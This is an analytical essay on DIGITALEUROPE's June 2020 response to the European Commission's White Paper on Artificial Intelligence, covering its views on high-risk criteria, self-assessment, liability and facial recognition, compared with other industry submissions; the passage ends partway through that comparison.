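# DIGITALEUROPE's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

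## The White Paper and DIGITALEUROPE's position before the consultation

DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of the digital technology industry, responded to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with a 31-page position paper dated 12 June 2020. In a White Paper, the Commission sets out options for a future law and invites comments before drafting it. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) supported rules for high-risk AI but wanted them to have a narrow scope. It preferred companies' own governance and existing sector law to new checks before sale.

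The paper records what a large part of the industry wanted before the Commission began drafting the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) was still making its argument about sector law in February 2026, when it wrote that industry had "long argued" for applying AI requirements through the laws that already govern regulated products. Three months later EU negotiators agreed that machinery makers would no longer face two assessments, one under the AI Act and one under machinery law. In *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release on the deal, DIGITALEUROPE celebrated that change and complained that medical devices still fell under both regimes.

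### Whom DIGITALEUROPE represents

In June 2020 DIGITALEUROPE had 74 corporate members and national trade associations from 29 countries. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and European industrial firms such as Siemens, Bosch and Airbus. The national associations included Germany's Bitkom and Britain's techUK.

DIGITALEUROPE's membership was wider than "Big Tech". Between November 2019 and June 2020 the membership list gained Bayer, Eli Lilly, Roche and UnitedHealth Group; Johnson & Johnson and Siemens Healthineers were already on it. Makers of medical products already have to satisfy regulators before they sell anything, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the procedures they know to an extra one for AI. A company that sells recruitment software may have no existing procedure to follow. An association that speaks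 for both kinds of company can easily agree on "use existing law", though this means keeping a familiar procedure for the first and may mean having none for the second.

DIGITALEUROPE was also one of the Commission's advisers. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, civil society and industry to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). The group was to advise on future policy and on the ethical, legal and social issues that AI raises. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE's Director-General, was a member. She was co-rapporteur for the assessment list in the group's Ethics Guidelines of April 2019, a set of practical questions for organisations that build or use AI, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She was also co-rapporteur for the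 chapter on governance and regulation in the group's policy recommendations, published two months later (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019). The association particularly praised the recommendation to regulate by principle, in proportion to risk, and on top of existing law, but said it disagreed with some of the other recommendations, which it did not name.

Critics thought business had too much weight in the group. The article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* counted 26 business representatives among 56 members and described DIGITALEUROPE as another direct advocate for the large technology firms. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. The totals differ because membership changed, but industry made up about 46 per cent in both counts.

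DIGITALEUROPE's June 2020 response praised the Commission's risk-based approach, which the association's own Director-General had helped recommend to the Commission a year earlier as a member of the expert group. The group finished its work only in July 2020, so the association was still an official adviser when it answered the consultation. Where the Commission and DIGITALEUROPE agree, both positions may therefore come from the expert group, and agreement alone does not show that the consultation response persuaded anyone.

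### What it had already asked for

Three months before the White Paper, on 13 November 2019, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) published ten pages of recommendations on AI policy. Its main request was that policymakers first examine whether existing law was fit for purpose and look for specific gaps, and only then consider new prescriptive rules. Where they found a gap, the association preferred guidance or targeted adjustments, sector by sector if necessary.

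DIGITALEUROPE argued that AI is a family of techniques with very different uses. Software that helps to make decisions about a patient's health raises different concerns from software that plans deliveries, and the people affected need different information. DIGITALEUROPE therefore saw little room for a "one-size-fits-all" approach to transparency or other aspects of AI governance. It wanted technology-neutral rules, and sandboxes in which companies and officials could test products and policies. It favoured standards, codes of conduct and ethical review boards as ways to ensure accountability. It saw no pressing problem with liability, saying that the Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for defective products, and the Machinery Directive had "worked and continue to function well".

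DIGITALEUROPE released its next statement, *EU Digital Strategy* (2020), on 19 February, the day the Commission published the White Paper. In it, Bonefeld-Dahl supported the "targeted and risk-based approach" and welcomed the Commission's decision not to "rush to regulate". She asked the Commission to limit new regulation to "truly high-risk cases".

DIGITALEUROPE's general position was in place before the consultation had properly begun. The two earlier texts contain no method for deciding which cases are high-risk and no view on who should check an AI system before sale. The June response was the first to address those points, because by then the association had a concrete plan to respond to.

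### Why the Commission thought existing law fell short

One part of the White Paper covers funding and skills, and sets a target of more than €20 billion a year in AI investment across the EU. The dispute was over the other part, which the Commission called an "ecosystem of trust".

In the White Paper, the Commission had done some of the gap analysis that DIGITALEUROPE wanted. EU product safety law applied to products but in principle not to services, so an AI-based health or financial service could fall outside it. Outside a few sectors, it was unclear whether the law covered stand-alone software. The law also focused on risks present at the time of sale, but an AI system can change afterwards through updates or further learning. Even where a rule clearly applied, such as a ban on discrimination, the opacity of many AI systems could make a breach hard to prove.

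Further evidence came from the expert group's assessment list, which more than 350 organisations tested in the second half of 2019. DIGITALEUROPE had urged companies to join the trial. The Commission reported that existing law already reflected a number of the group's requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission did not list the sectors, which makes the finding hard to test, and concluded only that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed".

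### Which uses would count as high-risk

The mandatory requirements would in principle apply only to high-risk AI. The Commission proposed two criteria for identifying it, and a use of AI had to meet both.

One criterion was the sector. The law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors where significant risks were to be expected, and the Commission would review the list periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security. The other criterion was how the AI was used, because many uses of AI in a risky sector are harmless. For example, healthcare might well be on the list, but the Commission noted that a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would not normally create risks serious enough to justify legislation.

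The White Paper suggested judging the use by whether it produced legal or similarly significant effects for the people concerned, whether it could cause death, injury or significant "material or immaterial" damage, and whether those people could reasonably avoid its effects.

Requiring both criteria keeps the scope small, at a price. Suppose a bank uses AI to refuse loans. If the list of sectors left out finance, the system would escape the new requirements however badly it treated applicants. The Commission dealt with this problem through exceptional instances, which are uses that count as high-risk in any sector. It gave two illustrations:

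- AI for recruitment, and in situations that affect workers' rights.
- AI for remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance.

Remote biometric identification means continuously identifying several people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It does not include authentication, where a machine, such as an automated airport gate, checks that one person is who they claim to be.

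The Commission presented these as examples and added that it could consider further uses affecting consumer rights. The exceptional instances were therefore an open category attached to an otherwise closed list. DIGITALEUROPE objected to this open category in June.

### What providers and users would have to do

For high-risk AI the Commission outlined six sets of requirements, drawing on the expert group's guidelines:

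- Training data would have to be broad enough to cover the situations in which the system could become dangerous, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, for example by sex or ethnicity. Privacy rules would continue to apply.
- Developers would keep records of how they chose their data and how they built and tested the system, and in justified cases the data sets themselves. Authorities could inspect these on request, with protection for trade secrets.
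- Buyers would receive clear information about the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy. Separately, people would have to know when they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.
- Systems would have to be robust and accurate, give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attempts to manipulate them.
- Humans would have to oversee the system, to a degree that depended on its use. A person might have to approve every refusal of social security benefits, while for a refused credit card a review afterwards could be enough. For a driverless car, oversight could mean a stop button, or a built-in rule that the car stops in poor visibility.
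- Remote biometric identification would have its own rules. The Commission did not write them. It noted that data protection law already allowed such use only where it was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards, and it promised a European debate on what circumstances, "if any", might justify it in public places.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. A developer can control the training data but often has little control over what happens once a customer, the "deployer", starts using the system. The same rules would apply to companies from outside the EU that offered AI products or services inside it.

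### How a conformity assessment works

The Commission also wanted to use conformity assessment, a long-established part of EU product law, to verify compliance before a high-risk system reached the market.

The common rules are known as the New Legislative Framework, and their core is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). Under this framework, a product law sets only "essential requirements", such as the level of safety a product must reach, and technical standards supply the detail. A product that follows the relevant harmonised standard, meaning a European standard adopted for this purpose, is presumed to conform to the law. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its product meets the requirements.

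In this procedure, the legislator sets the requirements and picks one or more assessment procedures from a fixed menu of "modules", labelled A to H. The manufacturer designs the product and draws up technical documentation. An assessment of both design and production follows. If the result is positive, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the required marking (usually the CE mark) and may sell the product. Market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale, is a separate activity.

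The module determines who carries out the assessment. The European Commission's beginner's guide, *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009), gives module A, internal production control, as the simplest case. In this form of self-assessment, the manufacturer does all the checks that an outside body would otherwise do. The process leaves a file that authorities can examine, but nobody outside the company has to approve the product before sale.

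Other modules involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated as competent. It must be independent of the manufacturer and have no stake in the product. Under module B, for example, the notified body examines the technical design and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. Under module H, it assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. The law can also allow an accredited in-house body to do the work if it is separate from the design, production and commercial departments. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product in every case.

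Both sides of the later argument could find support in this framework. According to the 2008 decision, the manufacturer is best placed to carry out the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. But the decision also provides for stricter procedures as risk rises, and the 2009 guide gives products of low risk and complexity as the typical case for self-assessment, a description that high-risk AI does not easily fit.

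### What the Commission proposed to check, and by whom

In the White Paper, the European Commission called for an "objective, prior conformity assessment" of high-risk AI. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data used in development. Systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments. If a system failed the assessment because of its training data, the provider would have to fix the problem, for instance by retraining the system in the EU. The Commission accepted that some duties, such as the duty to provide information, were hard to check in advance, and it kept enforcement after sale alongside the new procedure.

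The White Paper left open who would carry out the assessments. Member states "could" entrust the task to notified bodies, and the Commission argued that independent assessment would increase trust. But it also wanted the AI checks to form part of the existing conformity assessment procedures for many products. Similar new procedures might be necessary only where no existing one was available. Existing authorities in sectors such as medical devices, aviation and finance would keep their powers, and the new governance structure was not to duplicate their work.

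DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to work through existing sector procedures, which the Commission already planned to do for products that had them. The remaining questions were what those procedures would have to check once AI was involved, and what should happen to high-risk software, such as a recruitment tool, that had no established procedure.

The Commission suggested a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk. Providers could meet the requirements for high-risk AI, or a similar set written for the label, and receive a quality mark. The requirements would then bind any provider that used the label.

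### The consultation timetable

The Commission opened the consultation on 19 February 2020 with a deadline of 19 May. It extended the deadline to 31 May and then to 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020). DIGITALEUROPE dated its response 12 June and posted it on its website on 17 June.

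## What the June 2020 response asked for

DIGITALEUROPE accepted the outline of the Commission's plan. It agreed that new duties should apply to high-risk AI and called the cumulative criteria "broadly, a workable approach". Its objections concerned which AI would count as high-risk and what companies would have to do if their products did.

### Drawing the boundary

DIGITALEUROPE offered two definitions of AI and admitted that neither was likely to be perfect. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The High-Level Expert Group's definition describes systems that gather data about their environment, interpret it and choose the best action to reach a complex goal. It includes systems that follow hand-written symbolic rules as well as systems that learn. Both definitions are broad enough to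 cover a spam filter, so any limit on the law's scope would have to come from the test for high risk.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted that test to weigh how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It also wanted the test to consider how an organisation uses the system, because the same software can be riskier in some uses than in others. For example, if a hospital uses a program to flag suspicious scans, a missed tumour is much less likely when a radiologist reads every scan than when the radiologist reads only the flagged ones.

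The response also asked the Commission to give more weight to the use case than to the sector when judging whether an AI application is high-risk. This would have changed little in practice, because the White Paper already required both a risky sector and a risky use, and DIGITALEUROPE would have kept the sector criterion.

In footnote 7, DIGITALEUROPE objected that the cumulative criteria for high-risk applications are circular. The second criterion is that an application's manner of use makes "significant risks" likely, but the term "high-risk" was supposed to explain what a significant risk is. DIGITALEUROPE concluded that the core concept is the risk assessment itself.

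The objection is partly right. The criterion is circular if one reads that sentence alone, but the European Commission went on to suggest indicators, such as possible injury or legal effects on a person, which are vague but give an assessor something to look for. The footnote matters more for the sentence it is attached to, in which DIGITALEUROPE called a risk assessment by developers and deployers the best way to fit obligations to actual risks. If the official criteria are not enough to determine what a system needs, someone has to decide case by case, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted the companies that build and use the system to do so. It did not say outright that companies should also decide whether their systems are high-risk. Elsewhere it discussed a "possible exhaustive list of high-risk AI use cases", which would leave that decision to lawmakers.

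DIGITALEUROPE asked that the category of exceptional instances, the uses that would count as high-risk in any sector, "not be open-ended", but it did not ask the Commission to delete the category. It singled out the suggestion that uses affecting consumer rights might be added. It wanted any additions to be based on evidence and consultation, and companies to have a transition period to adapt. This is reasonable for anyone who has to plan a product years ahead, but a harmful use that nobody foresaw would stay outside the rules until the process was complete.

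The request to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk is harder to defend. DIGITALEUROPE took the term to mean anything from economic or data loss to emotional distress, and feared that such a subjective concept would deter investment. But the European Commission had explained earlier in the White Paper that immaterial harm meant loss of privacy, limits on free expression, harm to human dignity, and discrimination, for instance in access to employment. Deleting the term would have removed all of these from that part of the test. DIGITALEUROPE could have asked the Commission to define the term using that list, which would have resolved most of the uncertainty.

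DIGITALEUROPE also wanted assessments to count the benefits of AI and the harm of not using it. It argued that strict rules might push a company to choose an inferior technology because it was easier to get approved, or to leave the work to people who also make biased decisions. For the same reason, it opposed accuracy standards far above those for other methods, and suggested that developers and deployers work out a reasonable level in their risk assessments. The comparison with existing practice is fair. Software that screens job applications, for example, should be judged against real recruiters, who also make mistakes. However, the employer gets most of the benefit from faster screening, while the harm falls on wrongly rejected applicants, and DIGITALEUROPE offered no rule for weighing the two.

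### Two examples of tailored obligations

DIGITALEUROPE opposed a single list of countermeasures for all high-risk AI and gave two examples to explain why. In the first, a high-risk system's results differ by race because developers trained it on data that was not diverse enough. DIGITALEUROPE said the law should address that particular risk, for instance by setting acceptable levels of accuracy across ethnic and demographic groups. In the second, a factory uses machine learning to predict collisions and disruptions on a production line. Ethnic diversity in the data is irrelevant there, and the factory needs another way to guarantee safety.

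The examples support the claim that different risks need different remedies. They give weaker support to the "principle-based approach" that DIGITALEUROPE drew from them, because a minimum accuracy for each ethnic group is a specific, measurable rule. It is in some ways stricter than the White Paper's call for "sufficiently representative" data, because a company could meet that requirement just by collecting the right data, even if its system still performed worse for one group.

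### Checks before sale

DIGITALEUROPE had reservations about ex-ante conformity assessments but did not reject them outright. It wrote that they "could be challenging in practice and often not the most ideal solution". It warned that smaller companies might be unable to afford repeated assessments, though it gave no figures. It proposed a preferred alternative, and a fallback in case the Commission went ahead with such assessments.

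As an alternative, DIGITALEUROPE proposed internal governance. A company would assess risks early, adopt internal standards for AI, plan for things going wrong, and appoint and train staff to make sure it kept its commitments. The law would encourage companies to do this without prescribing the details, because DIGITALEUROPE thought any specific set of mandatory governance requirements could be "very limiting".

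A voluntary certificate could strengthen the arrangement. It would cover the company's processes, whereas the White Paper envisaged checks on individual systems. For example, a firm that updates its software every month may need another assessment after a significant update if its certificate covers only one version of the product. It can release the update without going back to the certifier if the certificate covers how it builds and tests all its software. DIGITALEUROPE presented this as an answer to the White Paper's suggestion that systems which keep learning might need repeated assessments.

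DIGITALEUROPE's proposed process certificate addresses a real problem and resembles module H in EU product law, which covers a manufacturer's whole quality system. But module H is a formal way to meet a legal duty, while the certificate would be optional. DIGITALEUROPE did not say who would issue it and left the criteria and evaluation method for later. A process certificate also cannot show that a particular version of a product works, because a firm may follow its testing procedure carefully and still release a faulty product if the procedure does not test for the fault.

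If the EU did introduce new conformity and safety assessments for AI, DIGITALEUROPE wanted them to be self-assessments and to apply only in "the most high-risk scenarios", where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. The assessments should follow existing rules, and international and European standards should play a central part, as they do under the New Legislative Framework. Under this proposal, market surveillance authorities could make reasonable requests for documents if they believed a company had breached the requirements.

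### Would discrimination fall outside the checks?

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and consistently marks women down, but causes no physical injury. Under the White Paper, the software would be high-risk in any sector and would normally need an assessment before sale, but it would need no assessment under the fallback.

The fallback's wording covers conformity assessments as well as safety checks, although it appears under the heading "Robustness & Safety" and DIGITALEUROPE may have had only safety checks in mind. DIGITALEUROPE did not propose a pre-sale check for discrimination anywhere else.

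DIGITALEUROPE's best argument is that safety risks and "value-based risks" need different treatment, and it asked that any conformity assessment clearly distinguish them. Engineers have long tested whether a machine can crush a hand, whereas the fairness of a ranking depends partly on who uses it and for which jobs. Discrimination would remain illegal, and internal governance would have to ensure compliance with rules protecting fundamental rights.

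DIGITALEUROPE's own example of the biased training set weakens this reply. If the law can set an acceptable accuracy for each ethnic group, a tester can measure the system against that figure before anyone buys it. At least some discrimination risks are therefore suitable for advance checks. The fallback was also narrower than the White Paper's concept of high risk, which the EU's data protection watchdog, the EDPS (2020), already considered "too narrow" to protect fundamental rights.

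### Can companies judge their own risk?

EU product law accepts self-assessment for many goods because a manufacturer knows its own product best. But a company that finds a serious risk in its product creates extra work and delay for itself. It may also lack the expertise to find the risk.

Later evidence points to a lack of expertise. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. Some people who worked with the same system disagreed about its risk category. FRA (2025) reported in a summary of the findings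 that providers of software that assesses children's reading often failed to consider its effect on the right to education.

The interviews took place in five countries between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied. They cannot show how common the problem is across the industry. But companies had been free for years to develop the kind of governance DIGITALEUROPE favoured, though without the certificate and incentives it proposed. Those in the study had not extended their governance to fundamental rights.

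FRA concluded that self-assessment works only when well-resourced independent bodies back it up. DIGITALEUROPE could reply that it never asked for self-assessment without oversight. Under its proposal, deployers would assess risks alongside developers, sector regulators would keep their powers, and authorities could ask for documents. That is a serious answer when a machine injures a worker, because the accident alerts the authorities. It is weaker for software that ranks applicants, because an authority would need some reason to suspect a breach before asking for the file, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored anyone else.

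### Why existing sector law seemed sufficient

DIGITALEUROPE presented sector-specific law as the model for regulating AI. It devoted separate chapters to healthcare, manufacturing and transport, and argued in each that existing procedures already dealt with AI.

Medical devices are DIGITALEUROPE's strongest case. EU law classifies medical software by its purpose and the harm it could do. Software that informs a diagnosis, for example, goes into the highest class if an error could cause death or irreversible deterioration. As DIGITALEUROPE explained, the manufacturer needs a quality management system and must submit extensive technical documentation to a notified body, including results from testing the software against reference datasets and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. DIGITALEUROPE conceded that authorities and manufacturers needed more guidance on some points, such as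 systems that keep learning.

A machinery manufacturer must assess the risks before designing a machine. It defines the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how serious an injury would be, then reduces the risk and repeats the process. DIGITALEUROPE reasoned that a manufacturer who identified a risk from AI would remove it at this stage, and concluded that existing conformity assessment already covered AI safety.

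The conclusion holds only for risks that the manufacturer can identify in advance. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which accompanied the White Paper, made this distinction. Where a manufacturer can predict how an AI product will behave, existing law requires it to consider the product's use throughout its lifetime. But an AI product can change after it is sold, a difficulty the White Paper also raised. The Commission found gaps in several product laws, including the Machinery Directive. It noted that product safety law did not explicitly address faulty data, opaque algorithms or human oversight of self-learning products. It gave the example of a fruit-picking robot that classifies fruit correctly more than 90 per cent of the time but could still injure someone because of a shortcoming in its data.

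DIGITALEUROPE and the European Commission were closer than their conclusions suggest. The Commission agreed that technology-neutral safety law applies to products containing AI, and that producers should already anticipate whether their data is good enough for safe use. They disagreed about whether a general duty to make a product safe was enough, or whether the law should spell out what that duty means for data and oversight. DIGITALEUROPE's argument shows that machinery law applied to AI, but not that a manufacturer would know what to test.

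DIGITALEUROPE wanted any approval of AI in cars and commercial vehicles to take place within the existing type-approval procedures, which it called "rather strict". Under these procedures, a laboratory tests the vehicle on behalf of a national authority, which decides whether to grant the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell it anywhere in the EU. Manufacturers may assess only a very limited list of systems in-house.

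Two of DIGITALEUROPE's three model sectors rely on outside bodies that examine products before sale, and only machinery relies mainly on self-assessment. DIGITALEUROPE accepted strict third-party checks where its members already had them, but wanted self-assessment for anything new. A practical argument for this is that a second procedure could duplicate or contradict the first. Bonefeld-Dahl (2020), in *Europe’s digital and AI strategy*, warned against "an extra layer of bureaucracy" and asked for a "laser-like focus" on the few areas that needed something more.

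The objection that new checks would duplicate existing procedures does not apply where no procedure exists. None of the three sector chapters covers software for recruitment, credit or welfare decisions. DIGITALEUROPE argued more generally that developers can write, distribute and update stand-alone software quickly, so heavy testing before release could slow "innovative, low risk AI-powered solutions". However, the White Paper proposed mandatory checks only for high-risk AI. DIGITALEUROPE accepted that requirements for software outside existing product law could focus on high-risk uses, but it did not say what they should be.

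### Liability

DIGITALEUROPE saw "little to no gaps" in safety and liability law. Its main evidence on liability was the Product Liability Directive, which had lasted more than 30 years through many changes in technology. Under the directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless. DIGITALEUROPE would accept a clarification that software embedded in a product counts as part of it, but it wanted to see real-world cases in which the existing rules had failed before any larger change.

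The European Commission had pointed out a problem with that standard of evidence. Victims may need costly expertise to understand an AI system, and may be unable to see the algorithm or the data without help from the company that might be liable. Some would therefore never bring a claim, so a shortage of failed cases may mean either that the law works or that victims cannot afford to sue.

One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant has to disprove fault or causation. DIGITALEUROPE called this "a very sharp tool" and wanted the burden to generally stay with claimants. But it accepted an exception for high-risk cases where the technology made proof unreasonably hard. The producer could then have to show that it had complied with the applicable rules on safety and responsible AI. This concession is substantial because it moves part of the burden to the party that holds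 the records.

The Commission had also asked whether operators of some AI systems should face strict liability, meaning they pay for damage even if they did nothing wrong. DIGITALEUROPE would accept this only for harm to "life or limb" in public spaces, where the victim has no contract or other direct link with the operator. This would cover a delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian but not a robot that injures a patient inside a private clinic, although the patient could still claim under the existing rules. An operator could escape liability by proving that its system had not caused the damage. The Commission's examples included driverless vehicles, drones and delivery robots, so the two positions overlapped considerably on this point.

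DIGITALEUROPE argued that the White Paper's proposed rules on data quality, transparency and certification could remove some concerns about AI, and so "significantly reduce the need for new liability rules". But in its chapter on governance, it had asked the Commission to avoid mandating specific requirements and to prefer internal governance to pre-sale checks. These positions are in tension, because weaker rules would do less to reduce the need for new liability law.

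### Technology neutrality and an AI law

DIGITALEUROPE asked that the framework be "technology neutral where possible", like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A technology-neutral rule applies to an activity whatever tools people use for it. A law that defines and regulates AI is not neutral in this sense, but DIGITALEUROPE accepted such a law and proposed definitions for it.

DIGITALEUROPE can answer most of this charge. It recommended neutrality as a test for whether to intervene, so that lawmakers would write special rules only where AI posed a problem that other technologies did not. Its liability chapter noted that cars also have hundreds of suppliers, that some autonomous systems contain no AI, and that not all AI is opaque. Lawmakers who attribute complex supply chains, autonomy and opacity to "AI" will regulate some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones.

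DIGITALEUROPE used neutrality only to argue for restraint and did not consider that, applied consistently, it could widen the rules. A neutral law against unfair hiring, for example, would cover any software that ranks applicants, including a simple statistical formula that falls outside the definition of AI. FRA made a related point about the AI Act's definition when it warned that less complex systems can also discriminate.

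### Facial recognition

DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that remote biometric identification could affect fundamental rights, especially if misused, but proposed neither a ban nor a moratorium. It argued that the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already applied, and that the Commission should identify gaps in them before writing new rules. It listed benefits such as finding missing children and removing illegal images from the internet. It also listed faster entry to buildings, which is normally authentication, a use the White Paper had distinguished from remote identification.

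The response placed most of the responsibility on deployers, who decide whether a system suits a purpose. It said developers should explain what their systems can and cannot do, and try to reduce bias. In police work, it wanted a trained person to make any decision likely to affect someone's rights, such as opening a criminal investigation, and a competent body to oversee surveillance. DIGITALEUROPE also supported a broad democratic debate about government agencies' use of the technology in public places.

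These safeguards are firmer than those DIGITALEUROPE suggested for most other uses. In the same passage, it explained that developers' own procedures matter because some developers outside Europe may not be directly subject to EU law in the way that deployers are. This is the kind of gap in existing law that it had asked the Commission to look for, and the White Paper's plan to apply the new duties to foreign suppliers would have addressed it.

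### Labelling, funding and skills

DIGITALEUROPE thought a voluntary label for lower-risk AI was "premature". A label might help customers compare products, but it would not settle who was accountable when something went wrong, and the White Paper had left open how the label would work. If the Commission pursued the idea, DIGITALEUROPE wanted industry to develop the label based on standards, supervised by the Commission and endorsed by all member states.

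The six pages of requests on funding and skills conflict little with the White Paper. DIGITALEUROPE asked for programming lessons from an early age, university degrees that combine AI with other subjects, and retraining throughout working life. It wanted the EU to connect its existing AI research centres before creating a new one, to pay for laboratories where companies and universities could test AI together, and to process grant applications faster. It also asked for small companies to get help with finance, data and computing power.

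The Commission expected a clear legal framework to build trust in AI and so speed up its adoption. In its advice on small companies, DIGITALEUROPE agreed that they needed trust before they would start using AI, but wrote that additional AI regulation would not create it because these companies already found EU rules a burden. It offered no survey or other evidence for this. The argument also treats small companies mainly as businesses that have to comply with the rules. Many would buy AI from larger suppliers, and customers who cannot inspect a product can benefit when someone else has checked it.

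## How other respondents answered

The European Commission received 1,216 contributions to the consultation, according to Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. Six other business responses from June 2020 cover much the same ground as DIGITALEUROPE's:

- Comments by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry.
- ETNO's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Europe's telecoms operators.
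- AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the questionnaire completed by the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.
- AFME's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from banks and other firms in wholesale financial markets.
- Keidanren's *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), from the Japanese business federation.
- The response of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a policy centre at a law firm, as summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Response to EU Commission's AI White Paper* (2020).

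The six responses represent fewer than six separate opinions. Bitkom is a member of DIGITALEUROPE and dated its comments the same day, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence of what industry wanted. Bitkom and ETNO also appear to have shared text. Both complained that the White Paper left out public procurement and any reference to "national and transnational" lighthouse projects. Both noted that public spending makes up about half of EU GDP, and both wrote that the deployer or trader of an AI system "must not be left alone".

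| Respondent | Definition of AI | Test for high risk | Checks before sale | Voluntary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE | Accepts the OECD's and the expert group's | Sector and use, with more weight on use | Prefers internal governance; otherwise self-assessment for serious health and safety risks | Premature |
| Bitkom | Rejects both definitions in the White Paper | Sector and use, if the criteria for sectors are clear | Accepts them within existing procedures; fears bottlenecks | Supports the aim, doubts the method |
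| ETNO | Wants the expert group's | Sector and use, for direct risks | Accepts them for high-risk AI | Reasonable |
| AmCham EU | – | Specific use | Self-assessment, then surveillance after sale | Possibly helpful, but vague |
| AFME | Redrafts the expert group's | Same rules for the same activity in any sector | Opposes external assessment | Opposed |
| Keidanren | Finds the Commission's too broad | Too early to define | Wants self-assessment considered | Wants industry-led standards considered too |
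| CIPL | – | Impact assessment of each use | Consultation with regulators for the riskiest uses only | – |

A dash means that the questionnaire or summary does not address the point.

### What counts as AI

DIGITALEUROPE was among the most accommodating respondents on the definition of AI. ETNO also wanted the expert group's definition, and objected to the White Paper's looser description of AI as a collection of technologies combining "data, algorithms and computing power". ETNO pointed out that this description could apply to any software.

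Keidanren also worried that the Commission's concept of AI would include systems whose reasoning is not a black box. It conceded that no precise definition was yet widely accepted.

Bitkom and AFME both rewrote the expert group's definition. Bitkom described systems that their designers teach or that learn from experience, and left out the sentence that covers hand-written symbolic rules. AFME widened the definition by removing the condition that the system's goal be complex, but it also wanted to focus on systems that adapt, so that the law would not cover all automated systems. That focus could exclude many systems. For example, a model that learns from past loans and then stays fixed is AI under the expert group's definition, but might not be under AFME's.

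### Which uses are high-risk

All six business respondents wanted any new duties limited to the riskiest uses, but they disagreed about how to identify them. ETNO called the cumulative criteria of sector and use "very sensible". Bitkom argued for keeping both because a list of sectors alone would cover too much, while judging individual uses across the whole economy would be complex and bureaucratic. However, it noted that sectors increasingly overlap, and wanted the Commission to drop the sector criterion if it could not define a high-risk sector clearly.

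DIGITALEUROPE's emphasis on the specific use of AI was typical. AmCham EU made the same request and argued, in very similar words, that an application's risks depend on how a business integrates it into its operations. The journalist Stolton reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, another technology lobby, suggested also considering whether the worst possible harm would be irreversible. This would distinguish a fatal misdiagnosis from a refused loan, which a bank can reconsider.

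AFME argued that finance was not a high-risk sector because existing regulation already dealt with the risks. It also pointed out a weakness in the sector criterion, which was that a firm outside a listed sector could offer the same AI service without meeting the new requirements. AFME therefore asked for "same activity, same risks, same rules". This is a good objection, but it also works against AFME's request to leave finance off the list. If the rules follow the activity, a bank that uses a high-risk application has to comply whether or not finance is listed.

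CIPL wanted impact assessments to determine whether the law applied at all. Under its proposal, certain uses would be presumed high-risk unless shown otherwise, instead of having a fixed classification. DIGITALEUROPE did not explicitly go that far.

Keidanren thought it was too early to define high-risk AI. It argued that the risk comes from how people use a tool, and feared that a legal definition would discourage development in the areas it covered. It asked for guidelines instead of rules. Bitkom, a German member of DIGITALEUROPE, also saw no need, in principle, for a law specific to AI, whereas DIGITALEUROPE was prepared to accept one.

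DIGITALEUROPE accepted strict liability in a few exceptional cases, while Bitkom rejected any additional liability regime for AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation", in a comment quoted by Tallberg and colleagues.

ETNO accepted more protection than DIGITALEUROPE on two points. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk, whereas ETNO included significant "non-physical harm" in its description of high risk. ETNO asked only that the system itself pose the risk directly, so that an operator's AI for managing network quality would not become high-risk merely because a hospital used the network. ETNO also called biometric identification in public spaces "highly problematic". If the EU allowed it at all, ETNO wanted it always to count as high-risk, with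 additional rules to restrict its use.

### Who should check, and whether to add a label

DIGITALEUROPE's preference for self-assessment was common in industry. AmCham EU wanted companies to check their own high-risk systems before launch and authorities to investigate afterwards if they suspected a problem. AFME said external testing before launch would be "extremely intrusive".

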